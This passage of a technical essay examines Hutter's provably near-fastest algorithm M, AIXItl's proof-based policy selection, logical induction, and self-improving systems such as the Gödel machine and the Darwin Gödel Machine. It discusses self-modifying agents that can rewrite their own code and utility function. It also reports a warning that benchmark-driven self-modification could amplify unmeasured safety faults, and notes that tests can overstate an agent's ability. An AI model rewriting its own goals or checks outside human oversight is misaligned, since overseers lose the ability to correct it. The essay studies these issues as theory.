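M needs neither a quick check nor the factor 2^(ℓ(p)). It starts from a program p₀ that solves the problem, however slowly, or from a formal specification of the solution. For an input x, it runs three processes at the same time:

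- Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in a formal system, in order of length. A useful proof shows that some program p gives the same output as p₀ for every input, and that p never takes more than t_p steps. Here t_p is a second program, which computes a number of steps from the input. A puts the pair (p, t_p) on a list.
- Process B gets another 10%. It computes t_p(x) for all pairs on the list in parallel, giving each a share of 2^(−ℓ(p)−ℓ(t_p)), and records which program has the smallest bound so far.
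- Process C gets 80%. It runs the program with the smallest bound, or p₀ if there is no bound yet, for 1 step, then from the start for 2 steps, then for 4, 8 and so on. It changes to a better program only between these periods. As soon as a program finishes, M prints the output and stops.

If M ignored the bounds and ran all the programs on the list in parallel, each would get only a fraction of the time, and the factor 2^(ℓ(p)) would return. The bounds let M focus its running time on one program. Only process B still uses the shrinking time shares of Levin search, and they slow M less there because a bound is usually much quicker to compute than the answer. For example, the bound for multiplying two n × n matrices in the standard way is 2n³, which takes a few operations on the number n to compute.

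Hutter proves that M needs at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_{t_p}(x) + c_p

steps, for every program p that has such a proof. The middle term contains the time it takes to compute the bound, and the constants d_p and c_p do not depend on x. Nobody needs to know p, its bound or the proof in order to write M down, so the inequality also holds for programs that nobody has discovered.

The factor 5 comes from C's doubling periods. Suppose B has found a program with a bound of 1,024 steps. The period of 1,024 steps can just fail, because Hutter requires the program to finish in fewer steps than the period has. The period of 2,048 steps is enough. All the periods together have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 steps, or four times the bound. Since C has only 80% of the time, M as a whole needs five times the bound. (This counts the last period in full, although the program finishes halfway through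 it.)

The two constants are

d_p = 40 · 2^(ℓ(p) + ℓ(t_p))

c_p = 40 · 2^(ℓ(proof) + 1) · O(ℓ(proof)²)

Most of c_p is the time needed to reach the right proof by checking every string in turn, as in AIXItl's setup. Process A gets only 10% of the computation time, which multiplies this by 10. Another factor of 4 covers the delay before C switches to the new program, since C may have just started a long period with a slower one. The formula for d_p follows in the same way from p's share of process B.

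For a program of 100 bits with a time bound of 50 bits and a proof of 1,000 bits, d_p is about 6 × 10^46 and c_p is about 9 × 10^308, if the O hides no further constant. On a computer that does 10^18 steps a second, c_p is 3 × 10^283 years, which is 80 times the setup time of AIXItl for proofs of the same length. If p takes a billion steps, the term with the factor 5 adds five billion steps, or five billionths of a second.

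On any input of practical size, then, A finds nothing useful before M stops, so C runs p₀ the whole time. M therefore behaves like the given program, but runs up to five times slower.

### Reducing the constants

Giving C a larger share of the time lowers the factor from 5 to 4 + ε, for any ε above 0, but d_p and c_p grow in proportion to 1/ε. In 2002 Hutter could not reduce the factor further, but his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives it as 1 + ε.

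To achieve this, C can continue its current program instead of restarting it, and switch to a new program only if the new program's whole bound is smaller than what remains of the current one. If the current program has a bound of 1,000 steps and has run for 600, C does not switch to a new program with a bound of 500, but does switch to one with a bound of 300. The bound on the remaining steps therefore never rises. Once B has computed t_p(x), C needs at most t_p(x) more steps, and C can be given nearly all of the computation time.

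The additive constant is harder to reduce. If M solves the same problem for many inputs, process A can continue from where it stopped, so c_p adds to the running time only once. Hutter also suggests replacing the enumeration of proofs with better theorem provers. More speculatively, he proposes using "transparent" proofs, which a computer can check exponentially faster under certain conditions, and hopes this would reduce both constants to their logarithms. But c_p is so large mainly because there are so many candidate proofs, and faster checking does not reduce their number.

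Chedid claims to eliminate the additive constant. The algorithm is a Levin search over proofs instead of programs, and its stated running time is O(ℓ(f)²) · t_p(x), where f is the proof about p and its bound. For a 1,000-bit proof and a program that takes 10^9 steps, that is about 10^15 steps. The computer that would need 3 × 10^283 years for M would take a thousandth of a second.

The algorithm can't be that fast. In phase t it looks only at proofs of up to log₂ t bits, so it does not reach a 1,000-bit proof before t = 2^1000, however fast p is. Chedid assumes that the algorithm stops in some phase T ≤ t_p(x). With a 1,000-bit proof, this can hold only for inputs so large that p takes more than 2^1000 steps.

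Without that assumption, T must be at least ℓ(f) · 2^(ℓ(f)), because the algorithm writes out only t · 2^(−ℓ(f)) characters of each proof in phase t. T must also be at least 2^(ℓ(p)+ℓ(t_p)) · time_{t_p}(x), or the algorithm doesn't finish computing the bound. These are the same two extra terms as in M's bound, and Chedid's method multiplies them by ℓ(f)². Even this factor is too small, because late phases also check proofs longer than f. So the variant is simpler than M but has a worse guarantee.

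### Why Blum's theorem does not rule M out

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs, so no algorithm can stay within a factor of 5 of every program's running time. The result is an endless sequence of faster and longer programs, and no algorithm can produce the whole sequence.

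M's speed guarantee covers only programs that have proofs. M itself solves the problem, so by Blum's theorem some program q is far faster. For example, q can be chosen so that M takes more than the square of q's time on nearly all inputs. If q had a proof of correctness and a tight time bound that was quick to compute, M would be only about five times slower than q on large inputs, so q must lack at least one of these. Hutter considers the restriction mild in practice, because people who invent an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually prove that it is correct and often that it is fast.

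He also derives a surprising corollary. If M starts from the shortest program provably equivalent to p₀, M is only a constant number of bits longer than that program and has the same time bound, apart from the constants. So a single program can be nearly the fastest and nearly the shortest, and searching among longer programs can save only a fixed number of steps.

Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that M is not provably equivalent to p₀ in M's own formal system. M accepts every proof it finds in that system, so Gödel's theorem rules out a proof within the system that M is always right. The same applies to an AIXItl candidate that accepts proofs in AIXItl's own system. M is therefore outside the class of programs it is compared with, as AIXItl is, though for a different reason.

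### Matrix multiplication, then and now

Hutter illustrates M with the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The standard method takes n²(2n − 1) steps if each addition or multiplication of two entries counts as one. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes c · n^2.81 steps for some constant c. Given only the standard method as p₀, M takes at most 5c · n^2.81 steps plus terms that are negligible for large n.

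Hutter then considered a hypothetical program that multiplies matrices in d · n² log n steps, for some constant d. Nobody had such a program, and he didn't know whether one was possible. If both the program and the required proof existed, M would take at most 5d · n² log n steps plus a constant.

OpenAI answered the question on 24 November 2026 with an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that any method that works by arithmetic on the entries needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For large n this exceeds every multiple of n² log n, so no such method can be as fast as Hutter's hypothetical one. The theorem doesn't cover programs that also work on the individual bits of the numbers, and M could use such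 programs too.

The other half of the result is that there are methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. OpenAI had proved this in October without constructing the algorithms. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm. Like Strassen's, it divides the matrices into blocks. It uses a v × v grid of blocks and far fewer than v³ block multiplications. For every γ > 0, there is a version that takes O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations on integers.

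Anyone writing the program needs Pass's construction, but M's guarantee does not depend on it. A finite calculation shows whether any particular list of block products adds up to the right answer, and a formal system can carry out that calculation even if nobody has ever seen the list. So M has had an exponent of 9/4 since 2002, when the best proven exponent was about 2.38.

M is still not useful for multiplying matrices. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous, and M adds c_p. Even with an unrealistically short proof of 1,000 bits and no other constants, c_p is larger than 5 · n^(9/4) until n reaches about 10^137, at which point the matrix has about 10^274 entries.

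### What nobody learned about 3-SAT

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula has n variables and consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must hold. Trying every combination of true and false takes about 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, which is called the exponential time hypothesis.

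AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), takes

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps for a formula with n variables and m clauses. The exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n, so the algorithm is subexponential. The proof also exists, with a slightly weaker bound, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A separate algorithm appears in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), again with a Lean proof.

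Suppose someone had written down M in 2002 with exhaustive search as p₀. OpenAI's algorithm provably gives the same answers as exhaustive search, within a time bound that is quick to compute. If M's formal system can express the proof, M takes at most five times that bound plus the two extra terms, so it is also subexponential and has been a counterexample to the exponential time hypothesis since Hutter published it.

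Nobody knew this, and for another 24 years researchers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. Hutter's theorem guarantees that M is about as fast as the best provable program, but it does not show how fast that program is. To find out, someone had to discover the algorithm by other means. It is still unknown how fast M is on the travelling salesman problem, to which the new result does not apply. The best known algorithms for that problem take roughly 2^n steps, and M may or may not be much faster.

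Levin search had a similar property even earlier. Finding values that make a formula true is an inversion problem, since checking them is quick. OpenAI's algorithm can find them by fixing one variable at a time and testing whether the rest of the formula can still be true. Because this subexponential program exists, Levin search has been subexponential since 1973 on every formula that can be true, and it needs no proof for this. On other formulas it never stops, whereas M eventually outputs "no".

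We can roughly estimate how long M would search for the proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a newer, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that is 18 pages long. At 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, the proof takes up 432,000 bits, and a formal version that spells out every step would be longer. The constant c_p is then more than 10^130,000 steps. By comparison, the AI model that found the core of Anthropic's algorithm needed 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) of output. The constant is so large because of how M enumerates proofs, and finding an algorithm of this kind doesn't require that many steps.

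In this example, OpenAI's algorithm itself is a bigger obstacle than c_p. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the stated bound is still an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula. With 2^131071 variables, exhaustive search takes about 2^(2^131071) steps, and c_p is tiny by comparison. So even if M had the proof from the start, it would gain nothing from this algorithm on any real formula.

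### M and AIXItl compared

| | M | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| Task | compute a given function | collect reward from an unknown environment |
| What a proof must show | same output as p₀ on every input, and a time bound | the program never claims more than its value V |
| Limits set in advance | none | t, l and l_P |
| Program it follows | the one with the smallest time bound | the one with the highest claim in each cycle |
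| Cost | factor 5 plus two extra terms | factor 2^l in every cycle, after the setup |
| What the theorem is about | actual running time | claimed value |

All the programs on M's list give the same output, so picking a bad one only wastes time. AIXItl's candidates propose different actions, and a bad choice reduces its reward. For the same reason, M can change programs freely, while AIXItl can lose a large reward by changing from Patient to Hasty.

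The version of M described so far gives one answer and stops. Hutter also sketches a version for endless streams of input and output, which is closer to an agent's situation. It stores both streams so that C can replay them for each new program. B restarts after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps to take account of the longer input, while A continues. Because a program that takes over is provably equivalent to its predecessors, its outputs in the replay are the same as those M has already given. In AIXItl, a candidate that takes over may face a situation that its own choices would never have led to.

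But M needs a p₀ that determines the right output for every input. For an agent, the obvious choice is the definition of AIXI, which determines an action after every history. No program computes those actions, so none is provably equivalent to the definition, and M would never find anything to run. AIXItl avoids this problem because its candidates need only a proven lower bound on their own value, not equivalence to AIXI.

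Hutter calls AIXItl a precursor of M for one particular case, in which programs provably give or approach the right answer but have no good time bound. There is always one valid bound, which is to run p and count its steps, but computing it takes as long as running p. Inserting it into the theorem gives a total of

(5 + d_p) · time_p(x) + c_p

and d_p contains the factor 2^(ℓ(p)). So in this case M has the same kind of multiplicative cost as Levin search and AIXItl, and it has the additive constant as well.

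### Could M remove the factor 2^l?

In a footnote to the 2003 paper, Hutter calls M an "elegant *theoretical* solution" to the problem of removing the factor 2^l from AIXItl's computation time. He doesn't explain there how to apply M to an agent.

The most direct way to apply M to AIXItl would be to use AIXItl's algorithm p* as p₀, which is possible because p*, unlike AIXI, is computable. M would then take the same actions as AIXItl, including its mistakes, and in the long run would be about as fast as the fastest program that provably takes those actions.

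How much time this saves depends on whether such a program can find the highest claim without running all the candidates. In the RSA example, AIXItl's candidates together carry out trial division. An equivalent program has to decrypt the same messages, so it must break the same keys. Better methods than trial division exist, and M could use one with the required proof. But the running time of the number field sieve, the fastest known method for large keys, depends on unproven assumptions, so M would have to count steps instead, which brings back the factor d_p. More generally, M can exploit a shortcut through the 2^l candidates if a provable one exists, but Hutter's theorem doesn't show that one does.

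One could also copy M's division of labour. Each candidate would consist of a quick calculation for its claim and a slower one for its action. In every cycle, the agent would compute all the claims but only the winner's action. Suppose l is 100, a claim takes 1,000 steps and an action takes 10^9. The cost per cycle then falls from about 10^39 steps to about 10^33. This is a million times less, but the factor 2^l is still there and now multiplies the time for the claims. (The candidates that lose would also have to catch up on their calculations before they could take over.)

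In M, the corresponding term, d_p · time_{t_p}(x), matters little because inputs can grow. For large matrices, computing 2n³ takes a vanishing fraction of the time needed for the multiplication. An agent that gets the same t steps in every cycle can't rely on this, so the time spent comparing claims never becomes negligible. Good claims are also much harder to compute than time bounds. A chess program can't evaluate its position without analysing it, and that analysis takes most of the computation needed to choose a move.

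## What is lost by trusting only proved claims, and what could replace proof?

AIXItl ignores every policy that lacks a short proof of VA(p), the statement that the policy never overstates its value. This excludes programs like Boast, but also policies that would have earned high reward. Hutter lists two groups of them among the limitations of his construction.

### Policies that AIXItl cannot use

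Some programs find good actions quickly but would need far longer to show how good those actions are. Such a program can claim only a low value for its actions, so AIXItl rarely or never follows it. Hutter thinks that beyond a certain complexity, no policy constructs good outputs without some sort of justification along the way. But he concedes that a program may be unable to translate this justification into a reasonable estimate of V in the time it has.

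A strong chess program's evaluation is hard to translate into a claim. The program may rate a position as slightly better for White, but a claim has to be a lower bound on a sum over all environment programs. The direct way to get such a bound is to take one opponent that fits the history, say an environment program of 500 bits, play out the rest of the game against it, and claim 2^(−500) times the reward. To do this, the program has to choose all its later moves within the current cycle. If 40 moves remain, it can spend at most t/40 steps on each on average. A program that needs more than half of t to find a good move doesn't have time to find a second.

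Trained policies are a harder case for Hutter's reply. A neural network can pick a move in a single pass, and the move is justified mostly by the network's success in earlier games. A second network may estimate the chance of winning, and its estimates may be right on average over millions of games. But VA(p) covers every history, so a single overestimate makes VA(p) false, even in a position that nobody will ever reach.

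The other group consists of programs for which VA(p) is true but has no proof, or none within l_P bits. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contains an example that carries over to AIXItl. A hypothetical slow program, prg, always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. One can prove it only for one input at a time, by running prg on that input.

Suppose a box with buttons A and B has a single environment program, with weight 1/4. In cycle k, the box gives a reward of 1 for pressing A if prg(k) is at most 2, and 0 otherwise. It always gives 0.01 for pressing B. The agent plans only one cycle ahead. A candidate p that presses A and outputs the value 1/4 is a valid approximation, because prg never outputs more than 2. But VA(p) is then equivalent to the statement that prg never outputs more than 2, which has no proof. For a candidate that presses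 B and outputs the value 0.0025, VA(p) is easy to prove. AIXItl therefore presses B in every cycle and gets a hundredth of the reward it could have had.

If the last cycle m is fixed, a proof for the first candidate exists, since one can run prg on every number up to m. The proof has to record all those runs, so it will be far longer than l_P if prg is slow enough. A candidate could also run prg(k) during cycle k and claim 1/4 once it has the result, but this works only while prg(k) takes fewer than t steps.

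Hutter says that requiring rigorous proof and searching for it blindly make AIXItl inferior to human thinking only in computation time, not in output quality. That may be true if the limits can grow with the problem. With fixed limits, the box is a counterexample, because a person who had tried A a few times would keep pressing it.

### A game about hashes

The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game in which pressing 1 always earns a dollar, but the agent lacks a proof about the current round. In round n, the agent sees a 512-bit string h_n, presses 0 or 1, and only then sees the 256-bit seed s_n whose SHA-512 hash is h_n.

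The game looks easy for AIXI, which has unlimited computation. The shortest environment programs that fit the history store one 256-bit seed per round and compute the hashes from the seeds. The simplest of these programs keep rewarding 1, so AIXI should press 1 nearly every time.

An AIXItl candidate can check such a program against all finished rounds, but not against the current one, because it has seen the hash h_n but not the seed s_n. At most one in 2^256 strings of 512 bits is the hash of a 256-bit seed. The seed s_n is itself a short proof that h_n is such a hash, but finding it could take 2^256 attempts.

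The candidate therefore has to base its claim on environment programs that it can show are consistent with the history. These store seeds for the earlier rounds and the string h_n for the current one, so they treat round n as an exception. Some of them reward pressing 1 in that round, and others reward pressing 0. The history doesn't favor either kind, because no earlier round was an exception, so their relative weight depends only on the programming language. If the rule "reward 1 as before" is two bits shorter than its opposite, claims for pressing 1 are about four times as high, and AIXItl presses 1. If the opposite rule is shorter, AIXItl presses 0, even in the millionth round.

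A commenter objected that the strings have nothing to do with the reward, so if AIXItl failed here, it would also have to fail when both strings were random noise. The post's author replied that if a reliable test showed that h_n was not a hash, the agent would know that the game had changed and that its experience might no longer apply. According to the author, AIXItl treats its failure to prove that h_n is a hash like such a test result.

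Counting bits supports the author on this point. An environment program that treats both strings as noise must store 768 bits per round. After 1,000 rounds it is about 512,000 bits longer than one that uses the hash function, whereas an exception for the current round adds fewer than 300 bits. The noise program gives a reward for 1 in every round, but its weight is far too small to affect the claims. If the strings were noise, no shorter program would fit the history, and AIXItl could learn from the rewards.

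The argument as a whole is plausible but unproved. The author admits having no proof that AIXI itself would play well, and nobody has proved that inverting SHA-512 is hard. The bad outcome also requires a language in which the reversed rule is shorter. In other languages AIXItl presses the right button, but not because of anything it has learned.

The length limit l narrows the argument further. If l leaves room for a program that contains both SHA-512 and a guess at the seed, AIXItl's list includes a program for each of the 2^256 guesses, like the programs with built-in prime factors in the RSA example. In every round, one of them has the right seed, confirms it by computing one hash, and makes the much higher claim that belongs to an ordinary round. If l is too small for any program that uses SHA-512, all candidates must treat the strings as noise, and AIXItl can learn to press 1. So the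 game as stated can trap AIXItl only if l falls in a gap of roughly 256 bits between these cases. A hash function with longer seeds would widen the gap.

### Gödel sentences

AIXItl does not always lose reward when a proof is missing. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2003 that people would have no advantage over AIXItl in a quiz about such statements. Nobody knows for certain that a system such as *Principia Mathematica* is consistent. People believe it by induction, because they haven't found a contradiction so far. They can prove that the system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, but the system can prove that too.

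AIXItl's candidates can use induction in the quiz too, so a candidate can answer "true" without proving the sentence. It needs an environment program that fits the questions and marks so far, and can then count the reward that program would give for "true". The marking scheme may be a simple rule about the form of the sentence. The candidate can check the fit because the history contains everything it needs, unlike in the hash game, where the seed is missing. Yudkowsky expected AIXItl to do far better than people, who would get used to answering "true" and then be tricked by a sentence about their own answers.

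Because of Gödel's results, AIXItl has to exclude candidates that accept every proof in its own formal system. People who trust their axioms rely on a kind of inductive confidence that AIXItl's setup does not allow.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

In the hash game and in the box with prg, a sensible agent would have some confidence in a statement it cannot yet prove. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide this, because if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't computed the digit.

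Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard called logical induction, which they explain as a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. Every day, a slow deductive process adds to the list of proved theorems. Traders are polynomial-time programs that buy and sell shares at the current prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

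For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the statement is proved, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If at least one of φ and ψ must be true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit them.

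Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute such prices. It goes through a list of all traders, caps each trader's losses, gives less weight to traders further down the list, and adds up their orders. Each day it finds prices at which this combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount.

Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously with the price. If traders bought the statement "This statement's price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise, no price would be stable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, presents logical induction as a partial solution to the problem of reasoning without knowing every consequence of one's beliefs.

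The result that matters most for AIXItl concerns sequences of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on that are quick to write down but may be very hard to prove. If P_n(φ_n) is the price of the nth theorem on day n, then

P_n(φ_n) → 1

however long the proofs are. If the price kept dropping below 1 − ε, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make a profit of at least ε. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas could begin to trust the next ones.

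The statements "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" form a sequence of this kind. From some point on, the inductor is nearly certain of the statement about prg(n) by day n, long before prg finishes running on n. In the box, pressing A is better whenever the probability exceeds 1%, so an agent that used these probabilities would eventually press A in every cycle. A logical inductor also comes to trust the formal system it reasons about, which is the inductive confidence that Yudkowsky attributed to people.

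The theorem covers the hash game only when a fast program generates the seeds. The statements "h_n is the hash of a 256-bit seed" are then theorems that are quick to write down, and the inductor learns to assign them high probability. If the seeds come from coin tosses, no program generates the sequence, so the theorem doesn't apply. Garrabrant and colleagues say the market could include observations, such as the bits of a webcam image, but leave this to later work.

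"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that a good reasoner should have, and its algorithm has the first 12. The algorithm lacks two that an agent would badly need: it is extremely slow, and it cannot concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision.

No program can calculate how long to wait before trusting the prices. Suppose one could calculate, for every statement and every level below 100%, a day after which the price stays above that level if the statement is a theorem. Then one could find out whether a statement is a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price that is below some level after the day calculated for it. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement eventually stays a fixed distance below 100%. But no program can decide for every statement whether it is a theorem.

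Probabilities also work poorly with AIXItl's rule of following the program that claims the highest value. Suppose AIXItl admitted every program for which VA(p) had a probability of 99.9%, and a billion programs passed. Even if the probabilities were accurate, about a million of these programs would sometimes overstate their value, and the highest claim could easily come from one of them. Logical inductors can also estimate unknown quantities, so the agent could instead estimate V directly for each candidate. It would then tend to choose candidates whose value it had overestimated, and no theorem limits the size of the error on a given day.

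### Searching for proofs less blindly

Another option is to keep the demand for proof and find the proofs faster. Hutter suggested replacing enumeration with genetic algorithms and advanced theorem provers. AI models have since become very good at finding proofs. Their computer-checked refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, for example, took vastly less computation than enumerating proofs would have.

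A prover of this kind could take over step 1 of AIXItl's algorithm without making it less safe. It would write a policy together with a proof of VA(p), and AIXItl would check the proof as before. A mistake by the prover would waste time but could not get a program like Boast onto the list. The prover could write proofs hundreds of thousands of bits long, whereas a year of enumeration in the earlier example reached only 72 bits.

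Replacing the enumeration of proofs with an AI prover would lose the guarantee. Hutter's theorem covers every program with a short enough proof because the enumeration misses none of them. An AI prover would find some of these programs, and nobody could tell which ones it had missed. Running the enumeration alongside the prover would restore the guarantee, but only after the original setup time has passed.

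The factor 2^l also remains as long as AIXItl keeps every admissible program, since it has to run them all in every cycle. If it kept only the most promising thousand and ran each for 10^9 steps, a cycle would take 10^12 steps, which the computer in the earlier example does in a microsecond. The agent could be useful if those thousand policies were good, but its claims would not be guaranteed to match those of programs outside the list.

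No prover can help where no proof exists, as in the box with prg. In the hash game, a prover would have to invert SHA-512 within a single cycle.

### The Gödel machine

AIXItl's proof search never improves, however inefficient it is. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed as an alternative, can replace its own proof search along with the rest of its code. It starts with an ordinary policy and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected reward over its remaining life. The search looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

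utility of switching to the new code now > utility of continuing with the current code

When the search succeeds, the machine runs the new code, which may overwrite everything else, including the proof search and the utility function. It can adopt a new utility function only if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one.

Continuing with the current code includes the chance of finding other rewrites later, so the inequality also compares the new code with those rewrites. Schmidhuber derives an optimality theorem from this. If the axioms are consistent, carrying out the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the search to find another. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a first rewrite.

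The initial search improves on AIXItl's by trying programs that write proofs instead of trying the proofs themselves. It divides time among these programs as in Levin search. A very regular proof of a million bits may come from a program of 100 bits. The search then has to deal with about 2^100 programs, still far too many but vastly fewer than 2^1,000,000 proofs.

A proof of benefit can also be easier than a proof of VA(p), because it only has to show which of two utilities is greater. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof search. A machine with a long life ahead gains from this rewrite, whatever the exact utilities are. In another example, the machine has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home.

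Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine could start with AIXItl as its policy. Suppose the environment rewards every press of a lever. AIXItl would press nothing until it finished its setup, which took 3 × 10^281 years in the earlier example. The Gödel machine's utility function penalizes this delay. If the axioms state that pressing the lever brings reward, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the setup and start pressing. But somebody had to put that fact into the axioms, whereas AIXItl's candidates have to learn such facts from the history.

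A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, just as AIXItl ignores policies without proofs. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. This is unconvincing, since programmers routinely improve software by trying a new version and measuring the result, without proving that it is better. He also had to answer the objection that machines could not prove non-trivial theorems without human help, which the AI provers of 2026 have largely settled in his favour. But they don't solve the problem of writing down axioms about the real world that are both true and strong enough.

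### Testing instead of proving

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with a test because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For instance, a new testing tool may seem useful for a programming agent, but a tool that suits one setup can confuse the agent in another.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) consists of programming agents that rewrite their own code. It starts with a single agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The language model never changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent examines the logs of its own attempts at a programming benchmark, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new version on 10 benchmark tasks, and on larger sets if it does well. The new version joins the archive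 if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

The best agents had better editing tools than the first one. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose among the results. The table gives the share of tasks solved. SWE-bench consists of tasks in existing Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

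| Agent and test | Initial agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| The same agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| The same agent with o3-mini as its model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| The same agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| The same agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

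Current models are far stronger than the ones in this experiment, so the scores are useful mainly for comparison. The gains mostly carried over to other models and to the other benchmark, which suggests that the changes were real improvements, although the gain was small in the transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of their system. In one, the initial agent made all the modifications, so better agents didn't become better modifiers, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only its latest working agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

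Tests can overstate an agent's ability, which is the kind of error that VA(p) rules out. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The initial agent scored about 14% on both. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that were lucky on those tasks, so some drop was to be expected.

A benchmark also misses whatever its tasks don't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't cover safety, for example, repeated self-modification could make a fault worse with each generation. They kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits and saw no harmful behaviour.

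The DGM is also less free than Schmidhuber's machine because it can't change the rule for picking parents. It assumes that an agent with a higher benchmark score is better at modifying itself. One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and is expensive.

Related systems remove some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is the closest of these to Schmidhuber's inequality, in which the utility of new code also includes the rewrites it will lead to.

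Testing works for these systems because they can give every new agent the same tasks and go back to an older agent if the new one fails. But AIXItl has only one life, and its actions can have permanent effects. As Schmidhuber points out, measuring a policy's lifetime reward by trial would take the agent's whole life, so it could test only one policy.

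## What happens when AIXItl is part of the world it acts on?

A real AIXItl would be a physical machine, and its only lifetime would end when that machine broke. Hutter's definitions leave out the machine and its failure. In them, only actions and percepts pass between the agent and the environment, so the environment can't read or change the agent's program or memory, and computing has no side effects such as heat.

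Critics call this assumption Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and uses AIXI as its main example. The assumption causes more trouble for AIXItl than for AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, so there is no machine for the world to damage. But AIXItl is an ordinary program. *The Problem with AIXI*, an online dialogue between a defender and a critic of AIXI, points out that a large enough universe could contain it.

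Hardware errors are a simple example, because a proof of VA(p) covers the program p but not the chips that run it. With l = 100, AIXItl compares up to about 10^30 claims in every cycle. If faulty hardware inflated only one claim in 10^20, up to about 10^10 claims per cycle would be false, and AIXItl would take the action of the program with the highest one.

AIXItl would also have little reason to prevent such errors, because a candidate's value V is the reward it would collect if its program ran exactly as written. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2014 that AIXItl might learn that its memory matches its computations, but that it "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from changing that memory.

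### A copy too slow to simulate

If AIXItl can be a machine in the world, the world can also contain a second AIXItl. The mixture ξ includes programs for such worlds, since AIXItl is computable and its own program p* is short. *The Problem with AIXI* denies that ξ includes them, but only because it assumes that AIXItl limits the size of its world models. The denial would be correct for AIXI, since no environment program can compute what a copy of AIXI does.

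The time limit t causes a different difficulty. A candidate policy can't simulate a copy of AIXItl, because the copy needs about 2^l · t steps per cycle and the policy has only t. But the mixture that defines the candidate's value includes the right simulation.

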